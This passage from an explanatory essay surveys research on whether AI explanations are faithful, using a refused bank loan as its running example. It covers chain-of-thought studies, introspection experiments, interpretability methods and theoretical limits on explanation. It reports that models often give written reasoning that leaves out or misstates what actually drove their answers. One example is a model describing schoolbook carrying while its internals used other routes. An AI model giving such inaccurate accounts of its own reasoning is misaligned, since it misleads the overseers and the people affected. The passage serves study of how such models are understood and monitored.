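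Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without hints or preferences. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to a question and its reverse. For example, a model may answer "yes" when asked whether X is bigger than Y and also whether Y is bigger than X, with a different argument each time.

### The case against treating reasoning as an explanation

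Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain an answer unless someone has tested it. It need not list every calculation, but they want it to meet four conditions:

- **Causal relevance:** each step matters. If the officer changes "two missed payments" to "no missed payments" in the reasoning and the model still recommends refusal, that step was probably idle.
- **Causal dependence:** the conclusion comes from the stated reasons. It doesn't come from a manager's note that the reasons merely cover for.
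- **Completeness:** the reasoning includes every critical cause.
- **Soundness:** the steps follow proper standards, such as those of logic or law. Barez and colleagues admit that this is not strictly necessary for faithfulness, because a model can reason badly and report it accurately.

These conditions can go unmet even when the answer is correct. In one of their examples, a model writes that the long side of a triangle is 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without mentioning the mistake. Anyone who followed the written steps would get the wrong perimeter, so the model must have obtained the 13 in some other way.

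Researchers trace the problem partly to how language models work. A model carries out many computations in parallel, while a written argument presents one step after another. For example, a model may recall that the square root of 144 is 12 and also calculate it. If researchers delete the step "144 = 12 × 12" from the written argument, the answer stays the same because the model can still reach it another way.

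Models can also do useful work without writing anything meaningful. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that many leading models become more accurate when researchers add meaningless filler text, which gives a model more tokens to compute over but doesn't show how it reached its answers. On one task, filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.8 to 57.0 per cent, and on another from 71.8 to 81.8 per cent.

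Barez and colleagues also checked how often researchers overlook these problems. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, and found that 217 relied on the reasoning being a true account of the model's computation. An earlier version of their paper, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), counted 244. Among papers on medical AI, the revised figure was 14 out of 35. They want anyone who presents a chain of thought as an explanation to test it and report the results, but despite their title, they don't want people to stop reading chains of thought.

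### Is an omission the same as a falsehood?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint experiments treat incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. Any short account of a huge computation has to leave things out, but what it includes may still be true.

They tested whether reasoning that never mentions a hint can nonetheless carry its influence. Let $x$ be the question, $x_h$ the question with the hint, $c$ the reasoning written without the hint and $c_h$ the reasoning written with it. If $p_h$ is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, two differences separate the routes by which the hint can act:

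$$\text{direct}=p_h(x_h,c)-p_h(x,c),\qquad \text{indirect}=p_h(x,c_h)-p_h(x,c)$$

Zaman and Srivastava averaged the direct and indirect effects over many questions. In an invented loan example, suppose the model recommends refusal with probability 0.20 when it sees neither the manager's note nor reasoning influenced by it. Adding the note but keeping the old reasoning raises the probability to 0.35, a direct effect of 0.15. Leaving the note out but inserting the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.60, an indirect effect of 0.40. Most of the note's effect comes through the reasoning, even though the reasoning never mentions the note.

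With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models and all three sets of questions, so some of the hint's influence on the answers passed through the reasoning. This is evidence against the view that chains of thought never affect answers, but it helps the homeowner less. They would want to know about the manager's note, and they can't contest the note if the reasoning reflects its influence without mentioning it.

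Zaman and Srivastava also had models answer each question many times. With 16 attempts and the professor hint, one model mentioned the hint at least once for close to 90 per cent of the questions. They take this as a sign that single chains of thought are often incomplete. But a model with only a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint in each attempt would also have about an 89 per cent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 independent attempts. An officer normally reads only one attempt. For two less personal kinds of hint, extra attempts hardly made the small models more likely to mention the hint.

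### When the model has to write its reasoning down

Written reasoning should be more informative when a model can't solve the problem without it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, published in August 2025. It gave three models clues to mathematics problems that they had failed ten times out of ten. The answers were whole numbers and the problems weren't multiple choice, so a model that answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue.

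Some clues stated the answer. Others required work, such as an email with a puzzle and an instruction to add 4 to its solution. METR measured how well each model could solve a clue without writing out its reasoning. In 21,272 runs with clues the models couldn't solve without written reasoning, METR found three in which a model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue.

The result depends on how METR defines faithfulness. Its relaxed definition counts an explanation as faithful if the calculation is visible, even if the model gives a false source for it. For example, if the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", a model that writes that it multiplied 8 by 2 in a dream, then added 7 to get 23, counts as faithful. Under a strict definition, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even with difficult clues. METR also used an unusual prompt to make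 the models use the clues, and acknowledges that this may have made them mention the clues more often.

The findings are consistent if we separate the steps of a calculation from the reasons for starting it. When a model calculates whether the homeowner could afford 20 years of repayments, its answer probably depends heavily on the arithmetic it writes out. When it forms a general impression of an application letter, it may not need written steps, so the reasoning it gives deserves less confidence.

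Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.8's written reasoning reflected the model's later behaviour well. That is useful, but reasoning can match a model's recommendation and still omit what prompted the recommendation.

### Can a model report what is happening inside it?

To check a model's report about its internal state, researchers need to know what that state is. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, solved this problem by putting a known concept into the model:

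1. Lindsey recorded a Claude model's internal activity when a prompt asked about a word such as "dust", and subtracted the average activity for other words. The difference was a list of numbers representing "dust".
2. A new prompt explained that researchers could inject "thoughts" into the model, and asked whether it detected one.
3. Lindsey added the list of numbers to the model's internal activity while it answered.
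4. An answer counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before writing the word, and then named the right concept.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials when the concept was injected at the best layer and strength. A model that tended to answer "yes" could have produced some of these reports by chance, so Lindsey also ran 100 trials without an injection. None of the standard Claude models reported a thought in any of them. Lindsey then injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answered "no". The injections did not make it answer "yes" more often. The model also had to report the thought before naming it, so it could not have inferred the injection from reading the word in its own output.

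Most trials failed. After one injection of "ocean", the model said it detected nothing and then wrote that the ocean remained calm. Even in successful trials, Lindsey could verify only that the model had detected the injection and identified the concept. The model often added that the thought felt intense or out of place, but it may have made up such details.

Another experiment tests explanations given after an answer more directly. Lindsey inserted the unrelated word "bread" into Claude's side of a conversation and then asked Claude about it. Claude described the word as an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into Claude's internal activity from before the word appeared, Claude wrote that it had meant to say it. Its explanation therefore drew on earlier internal activity as well as the visible text. But the explanation was wrong, because Lindsey had supplied both the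 word and the apparent intention.

Recognising one strong, artificial concept is also much easier than explaining a loan decision. To explain the decision, the model would have to report how income, debts and payment history combined, and succeed far more often than one time in five.

### Training models to describe their own computation

Training might help models explain themselves better. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer three kinds of question: what an internal feature represents, how altering the model's internal activity changes its output, and how removing part of the prompt changes its output. They took the training answers from separate experiments on the model, so the training rewarded explanations for matching the experimental results, not just for sounding convincing.

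For the first kind of question, they compared several ways of describing internal features of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters. The first score in the table measures how well the descriptions agree with existing ones for features left out of the training. The second measures how well a description of ordinary internal activity, which mixes many features, predicts when similar activity occurs. Both scores are out of 100.

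| Source of the description | Separate features | Ordinary activity |
|---|---|---|
| A trained copy of the same model | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, a close relative, after training | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a larger relative, after training | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, from another family, after training | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| The description of the most similar training example | 58.5 | 38.9 |
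| The same model without this training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The second-to-last row is a check against memorising. A model that had only learned to repeat the description of the nearest example would score about 58.5 on separate features. The trained copy scored higher, so it had learned something more general. It also did better than the larger model, which suggests that similar internals help more than greater ability. However, Llama-3-8B did just as well, so a closely related model can have the same advantage as a model explaining itself. Strictly speaking, none of the models explained itself, because Li and colleagues trained a copy to describe the original.

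The third kind of question comes closest to what the bank needs. After such training, a model might tell the officer that it would have recommended approval without the manager's note. The bank could check this by deleting the note and running the original model again. A trained explainer would be most useful for long applications, where it could suggest which deletions to test first.

Training has limits as a remedy. The descriptions of internal features came from an automated method, so a model trained on them can learn that method's mistakes. Barez and colleagues report that earlier attempts to train models to reason faithfully had only partial success, and that on complex problems the models often went back to giving plausible reasons that hadn't caused the answer.

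### Using an explanation that may not be faithful

An officer can benefit from an explanation without knowing whether it is faithful, as the doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment did. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which a model reaches a correct diagnosis by recalling a similar patient from its training data, but justifies it with textbook medicine. A doctor can check the textbook argument against the patient's symptoms, even though it doesn't describe how the model found the diagnosis.

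Such checks can confirm that the stated reasons are true and relevant, but not that the model used them. A model that marked down applicants from one district could cite an applicant's real debt as the reason every time. To detect this, someone would have to change the district in many applications and compare the recommendations.

The homeowner needs a faithful explanation, since American and European law both require reasons that the bank actually applied. The bank therefore shouldn't copy the model's own explanation into a refusal letter, but it can test the reasons the model gives. If the model mentions missed payments, for example, the bank can remove them from the application and run the model several times, because its answers may vary. If the model still recommends refusal every time, a letter citing missed payments could lead the homeowner to believe, wrongly, that a clean payment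 record would have got them the loan.

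## Can researchers read a large model's reasoning from its internal workings?

If the bank deletes the manager's note and its language model then recommends approval, the bank knows that the note mattered but not what the model did with it. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to answer such questions by working out a neural network's computation from its internal parts. They have to find parts that mean something to a person, and then show how those parts work together to produce an answer.

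### Neurons and superposition

Researchers can start with neurons, the units that make up the bank's loan network. Each neuron passes on a result called its activation, and it fires when that activation is strong. In a language model, layers of neurons alternate with attention layers, which carry information from earlier words to later ones.

Many neurons fire on texts that seem to have nothing in common, which makes it hard to match each neuron to a single concept. Researchers call this polysemanticity. The leading explanation has been superposition, the theory that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping patterns of activation. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe, from superposition, which is one possible reason for it.

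Suppose a network has only two neurons for three facts about an applicant:

| Fact in the application | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 1 | 0 |
| Overdraft | 0 | 1 |
| Self-employment | 1 | 1 |

Neuron 1 fires for both late payments and self-employment, so an analyst can't tell from neuron 1 alone which of them the application contains, but can tell from both neurons' activations. A later unit that adds the two activations, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with zero will output 1 for self-employment and 0 for late payments or an overdraft alone. This fails for an applicant with both late payments and an overdraft, whose activations are also 1 and 1, so the unit outputs 1 as if the applicant were self-employed. Superposition works well only if the concepts that share neurons rarely occur together.

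### Untangling neurons with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate such overlapping patterns. It takes a list of activations $x$, converts it into a longer list of internal features $f$, and rebuilds the activations from them:

$$f=\max(0,\,W_e x+b_e),\qquad \hat x=W_d f+b_d$$

Training sets the weights $W$ and the constants $b$ so as to minimise

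$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises active internal features, so that only a few are active at once, and $\lambda$ sets the second term's weight.

In the example, the autoencoder might have one internal feature for each row of the table. It can rebuild activations of 1 and 1 by setting "self-employment" to 1, with a penalty of $\lambda$, or by setting both "late payments" and "overdraft" to 1, with a penalty of $2\lambda$. It will use "self-employment" because that penalty is smaller. This misdescribes the applicant with late payments and an overdraft, but it matches how the network then treats that applicant.

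A real autoencoder's features have no names, so people or another language model label each one by reading the texts in which it is most active.

### Tracing a circuit

A list of active concepts doesn't show how one leads to another. Researchers use the word circuit for a set of parts that together produce some behaviour, along with the connections between them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how Anthropic looks for circuits:

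1. The researchers train a replacement for the model's neurons. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives, whereas this replacement, called a cross-layer transcoder, predicts what each layer of neurons will output. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million internal features, of which about 235 were active for each token.
2. They run a prompt and copy the original model's attention patterns, which they then hold fixed. Wherever the replacement's results differ from the original's, they add an "error node" to make up the difference.
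3. They calculate how much each active internal feature contributes to every later one and to the next token.
4. They delete the parts that contribute little and group similar internal features by hand. The result is a diagram called an attribution graph.
5. They suppress or strengthen some of these internal features in the original model, and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

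The third step is simple because, with attention held fixed, direct effects add up. The total input to internal feature $t$ is

$$h_t=\sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier part $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed that internal features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which led, together with features for capitals, to "Austin". The graph also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The word "Texas" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, so nobody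 could have found this step by reading them.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The graph for 36 + 59 showed routes running in parallel. One estimates the size of the sum. Internal features for adding something near 57 lead to one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which leads to one for a sum near 92. Another route works out only the last digit. A feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to features for sums ending in 5. The results then combine to give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. Ameisen and colleagues also identified a route of intermediate precision.

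The researchers tested the graph by suppressing parts of it. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched 9 plus 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, because 6 plus 6 is 12, but the model answered 91. They warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. The broader result is more secure. Interfering with the last digit left the estimate of size mostly intact, and interfering with the estimate did not change the last digit.

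Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but the graph for that conversation contained the same routes as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and separately learned to add because training rewarded whatever internal calculation gave the right token.

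The schoolbook method and the parallel routes give the same answer, as Programs A and B did for the loan applicant, so checking Claude's sums could not have shown that the explanation was false. The graph is better evidence that Claude uses the parallel routes than that it uses no others, because it leaves out part of the computation. It can't strictly rule out that something like carrying also happens.

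Features were hard to label even in arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues, working only from text examples, at first thought the feature for "6 plus 9" represented sums ending in 5. The feature was also active in text with no written sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. There it helped the model predict the year 1995, apparently by adding the volume number to the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction became 1998.

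### How often does tracing succeed?

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published cases where the method worked, and even in these the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The replacement model is also an imperfect copy of the original. On a smaller model with 18 layers, it predicted the same next token as the original for half of a varied set of prompts, after the researchers had excluded the easiest ones. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, its reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent. That figure is an average over all the neurons' outputs, and the missing part may be the part that matters, so it does not follow that a graph explains 78.3 per cent of a decision. Error nodes make every graph reproduce the original answer exactly, so a matching answer is not evidence that the graph is right.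 Researchers can test a graph only through interventions. The effects of these interventions in the replacement were similar to those in the original one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

Some failures are easy to recognise, as when Claude refused a request in garbled spelling for malicious software. The graph was almost entirely error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Other failures are harder to notice because the graph looks like an explanation. When asked what year the Second World War ended, Claude correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph showed that a feature active on the right option led to the answer "B", but not how the model had recognised that option, because that happened in the attention layers. A bank could similarly get a graph showing that the model had marked refusal as the right answer, but not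 why.

Readers also have to choose between a graph they can follow and one that is more complete, meaning that it accounts for more of the input to the important parts. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for a short acronym to different sizes.

| Parts in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Each graph explains a single token. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person can usually understand a graph in outline within one or two hours, not counting follow-up experiments. If the bank's model writes 200 tokens of reasoning before "refuse", a graph for that last word may lead back mainly to the earlier text, and the analyst will then need more graphs to explain why the model wrote that text.

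### Are neurons readable after all?

These methods all assume that neurons are too tangled to study directly. Nick Cammarata rejected that assumption in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the start-up Goodfire, had earlier helped produce some of the evidence for superposition, so the essay partly corrects his own work.

The evidence came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. One of its neurons responded to both cats and cars, and Cammarata now believes it detected a V shape that they share. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer had seemed interpretable. Cammarata found that ordinary improvements to the network's design, without changing its size or training data, made 99 to 100 per cent of them easy to interpret. He blames the earlier difficulty on a poor design and weak tools.

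Cammarata thinks that when a neuron in a language model seems to do unrelated jobs, those jobs often developed from a single one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined arbitrary things.

His best-known figure comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model with public weights. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each direction is a pole. He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. These are shares of poles, not neurons. Among 100 neurons with 200 poles, the 20 poles outside the 90 per cent could belong to anywhere from 10 to 20 neurons. Even a neuron with one job at each pole can have two jobs in total.

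Cammarata cautions that the percentage depends on the weakest activation the auditor counts and on what the auditor regards as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and the score a rough pointer, which he kept because early reviewers wanted a number. Still, the score is very different from the result of a project he started at OpenAI in 2023, which found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Different models, tools and standards account for some of the difference.

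### What the November figures measure

Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that divides its neurons into groups called experts and uses only some experts for each token. The paper reports that removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations increased the model's loss by 2.9 per cent. Loss measures how far the model's predictions are from the actual next token.

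In each layer and for each token, the test kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. It did not change one expert that the model always uses. The strongest neurons differ from token to token, so the result doesn't mean that the model could work without 92.2 per cent of its neurons. A loss of 2.00 would have risen to about 2.06, and the typical probability of the correct next token would have fallen from 13.5 to 12.8 per cent. This is a small average change on ordinary text, but the change may be larger on a rare and difficult task. The test also doesn't show that researchers can interpret the neurons it kept.

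In a separate test of meaning, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. A judge model then used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text, but random text makes the task fairly easy. If a description mentions Colorado, the judge only has to tell a passage about Colorado from one about almost anything else, which is easier than telling it from a passage about Utah.

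A judge with high accuracy in such a test can also raise many false alarms in practice. Suppose a neuron fires in 10 of 10,000 passages, and the judge is wrong about 5 per cent of the passages where it fires and 5 per cent of the rest. The judge will find nine or ten of the real cases and wrongly flag about 500 other passages.

Tigges and colleagues also ran a harder test. They switched off a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put back activations that a judge had guessed from the neuron's description. For strong activations, this reversed 73 per cent of the recoverable damage. The descriptions therefore capture much of what a neuron does when it fires strongly, but less when it fires weakly. The researchers accept that some neurons do have unrelated functions.

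### Objections and later replies

*MIT Technology Review* collected reactions to Cammarata's essay in October, before the technical paper appeared. According to the summary in *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) adds that Nanda thinks Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far.

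Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far. He told the magazine that the news was not a full solution and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Hilton's 0.01 per cent and Cammarata's 90 per cent refer to different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. Someone could know the main function of nearly every neuron and still understand very little of how the model reaches its answers. Even if only 320 neurons in each layer matter for a token, there are 102,400 possible connections between those in one layer and those in the next. The November paper partly answers Potts by replacing a hunch about individual neurons with measurements, but it does less to answer Hilton.

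Later replies have supported parts of each side. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it makes the output "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. Making the model get a fact wrong usually meant changing many neurons, most of which represented concepts related to the fact. These results support Cammarata's view that the parts are readable, but they also show why reading a single neuron is not enough.

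inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the removal test on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9 per cent increase in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that the model had to keep for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has far more neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many for each token. By the share of active neurons, larger models look cleaner, yet a person trying to follow one of their decisions has more to read.

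In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but points out that the field set out to explain and anticipate unexpected, harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Descriptions that fit ordinary text may not help with that. Similarly, a neuron in a bank's model that responds to late payments in thousands of typical applications may do something else in an unusual one.

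### From readable parts to a reason for refusal

A medical example from Lindsey and colleagues comes closest to what a loan officer would want. They described a pregnant patient with severe abdominal pain and high blood pressure, and asked Claude which other symptom to check. It suggested visual disturbances. The graph showed that the pregnancy and the blood pressure had activated internal features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never named. When the researchers suppressed these features, Claude instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, a symptom of the gallbladder and bile-duct disorders it had also represented internally. The specialists had an intermediate conclusion, the facts that led to it, and an experiment showing that it affected the answer, which is more than labels for the parts. Lindsey and colleagues stress that this was a simple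 textbook case and that it doesn't justify trusting such answers without a medical expert.

For a refused loan, the equivalent would show which facts in the application led the model to conclude, for example, that the homeowner's income was unstable, and how much that conclusion contributed to the recommendation to refuse. A label such as "this neuron responds to self-employment" doesn't establish either. The neuron may fire because the letter mentions a business but have no effect on the recommendation.

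So far, the practical uses are more modest. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviour that further training had hidden in a model. A bank could look for neurons that respond to districts or foreign surnames, and have its developers check whether those neurons influence recommendations. This requires the model's weights, so a bank that rents a model over the internet would depend on the supplier.

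The bank would also be unwise to take a clean result as proof of fairness. Lindsey and colleagues say there is a significant chance that their method would miss a safety problem, so finding none is only weak reassurance. Potts was optimistic about the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), written before the dispute, but could not point to a success in AI safety. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on extensive tests of its behaviour in the near term, and invest in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail.

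The homeowner could do little with an attribution graph anyway. Most applicants would find a diagram of 55 connected parts no easier to understand than the formula that the Court of Justice considered inadequate. Someone at the bank would have to summarize the graph in a short letter, which could misdescribe it, for instance by mentioning late payments and leaving out the district. To check for such errors, an independent specialist with access to the model would have to compare the letter with the graph.

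## Why might explanation fail for highly capable systems?

A specialist can check the bank's letter against an attribution graph only if the specialist can follow the graph. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks that for the most capable systems nobody will be able to, however well researchers learn to read neural networks. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, makes two claims about superintelligent systems, which would be far more capable than any person:

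- **Unexplainability:** some of their decisions have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible.
- **Incomprehensibility:** some of their decisions have no completely accurate explanation that any human could completely understand.

Unexplainability and incomprehensibility have almost the same definition. They differ mainly in that the first emphasizes what the system can explain and the second emphasizes what people can understand. Yampolskiy exempts simple systems in restricted domains, such as a program that plays tic-tac-toe.

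### Yampolskiy's arguments

Yampolskiy gives the example of a mortgage lender that uses a neural network to assess a hundred facts about each applicant. Giving the applicant all hundred, with the network's weights, would be of little use. If the lender names only the top one or two, the explanation omits at least 98 others that also contributed, and the network's decision might have been different based on those one or two alone.

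Yampolskiy's argument treats an incomplete explanation as an inaccurate one. Suppose the lender writes, "With £5,000 less debt and everything else unchanged, we would have approved you." If the lender has run the altered file and the network approved it, the statement is accurate and easy to understand, though it doesn't tell the applicant everything. Sometimes a single fact settles the decision. Under the one-sentence rule from IBM's toolkit, a risk score of 65 leads to "bad" whatever else is in the file. Yampolskiy's conclusion follows only if an explanation has to include everything that contributed to the decision, and few people who ask for an explanation want that.

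Yampolskiy also compares explanation to lossless compression, which shortens a file so that a computer can rebuild it exactly. No method can shorten every file. There are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one, so at least one of the eight can't have a shorter code of its own. In the same way, Yampolskiy argues, some decisions must have no description shorter than the system and data that produced them. But the counting argument shows only that some strings can't be shortened, not that any decision by an actual AI system corresponds to one.

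Yampolskiy argues that a system restricted to decisions it can explain would sometimes have to reject the best decision, and that doing so could be unsafe. Rudin's examples suggest that the loss in decision quality is small for decisions based on tables of loan records, but nobody knows how large it would be for a superintelligent system.

Another argument relies on mathematical logic. For Yampolskiy, an ideal explanation proves that a decision is correct, as when a chess program shows that giving up its queen forces checkmate in 12 moves. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Yampolskiy likens decisions to mathematical statements and explanations to proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation.

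This confuses explaining how a program reached a decision with proving that the decision was right. When a program returns "refuse", the finite list of steps it carried out proves that it returned "refuse", so Gödel's theorem can't rule out an explanation of how it reached that result. At most, the theorem could rule out a proof that the refusal was right, and lenders have never had such proofs. Yampolskiy also concedes that the matching need not preserve what the decisions mean, so we can infer little about a decision from the fact that the statement about numbers matched with it is unprovable.

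Yampolskiy's appeal to human limits is more convincing. A five-year-old who asks where babies come from gets a simplified answer, and a younger child may hear about a stork. Yampolskiy expects a superintelligent system to have the same difficulty explaining itself to even the cleverest adult, and suggests that nobody could grasp a concept that required an IQ above 250. The figure means little, because IQ compares people with one another. Still, people have limited time, attention and short-term memory, and a machine could use far more information at once than they can. But children understand more as they grow up, and adults use notation, computers and help from colleagues to understand things they couldn't hold in their heads, so logic alone can't establish where the limit of human understanding lies.

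### A theorem about complete explanations

A mathematical result from May 2026 improves on the compression argument by taking into account how well the system performs. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved that the following four conditions can't all hold:

- The system works in a complex environment.
- It performs well.
- Its explanation is short enough for people to interpret.
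- The explanation is completely faithful.

The measure of complexity used here is Kolmogorov complexity, which comes from the theory of computation. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million repetitions of "01" fill two million characters, but one line of code can print them, so their complexity is low. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. For an AI system, the relevant quantity is $C(y\mid x)$, the length of the shortest program that produces the right output $y$ from the input $x$.

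Performance depends on the probability $Q(y\mid x)$ that the system assigns to the right output $y$ given the input $x$. The system's prediction loss, or log perplexity, is $-\log_2 Q(y\mid x)$, measured in bits. A system that gives the right output a probability of one in eight has a loss of three bits, and one that gives it a probability of one has a loss of zero.

An explanation $e_x$ is completely faithful only if a fixed computer program can use it to calculate, to any precision, the probability that the system gives to every possible output for the input $x$. The model's own code and weights meet this condition, but people can't use them as an explanation. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a small language model with seven billion parameters, stored at eight bits each, takes up 56 billion bits. A person reading day and night for a year would get through about four billion bits.

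If $|e_X|$ is the number of characters in the explanation and $L$ is the largest number of bits that any character takes up, the theorem states that, on average over inputs and right outputs,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log_2 Q(Y\mid X)\bigr]+\mathbb{E}\bigl[L\,|e_X|\bigr]\;\gtrsim\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[C(Y\mid X)\bigr]$$

The symbol $\gtrsim$ means "at least, apart from a fixed constant and a term that grows only with the logarithm of the explanation's length". The proof turns the explanation into a program:

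1. A computer uses the explanation to calculate the system's probability for each possible output.
2. It gives each output a code, with shorter codes for likelier outputs. An output with a probability of one in eight needs about three bits, the same as its prediction loss, plus a few bits of overhead.
3. The explanation and the code for the right output are together enough to print that output. Their combined length therefore can't be less than that of the shortest program that prints it.

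Suppose the right outputs have an average complexity of 1,000,000 bits and the system's average loss is 600,000 bits. A completely faithful explanation then needs at least about 400,000 bits, or 50,000 characters at eight bits each. The logarithmic term changes this by fewer than 40 bits. If the system's loss fell to 300,000 bits, the minimum would rise to 700,000 bits, because the explanation would have to account for everything the system now predicted better.

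Reading 50,000 characters at an ordinary speed takes about 40 minutes. But an explanation this short would have to be as dense as a compressed file, and a version in normal English would be several times longer. The explanation would also be hard to remember. The record for memorising pi is 70,000 digits, which Suzuki and Wang convert to about 233,000 bits.

### When the theorem matters

The theorem places almost no limit on explanations of a single refused loan. A program can always print an output by quoting it, so an output's complexity can't be much greater than its length. "Refuse" is one word, so the inequality allows a very short explanation. An output with a complexity of 1,000,000 bits would have to be at least about 125,000 characters long, roughly the length of a short book. The theorem therefore matters for systems that generate long texts, computer programs or images, and perhaps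 for thousands of decisions taken together.

A long output isn't sufficient either. The record of a million fair coin tosses has a complexity of about 1,000,000 bits. But the best predictor gives heads and tails equal probability each time, so its loss is also 1,000,000 bits, and the inequality doesn't require any explanation of the predictor. The sentence "each toss has an even chance of coming up heads" explains it completely.

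Suppose the right output is always the same patternless string of a million bits, and the system always gets it right. Its loss is zero, but a complete explanation has to contain essentially all million bits. Suzuki and Wang use a fixed string like this to prove that an entirely predictable output can be arbitrarily complex. Their theorem is a serious obstacle to explanation when the right outputs are intricate and the system predicts them well.

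There may be no short program that writes good text, but nobody can calculate whether there is, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Suzuki and Wang rely on history instead. No system wrote good text before large language models, which suggests that no short program can. This is a reasonable guess, but people's failure to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists.

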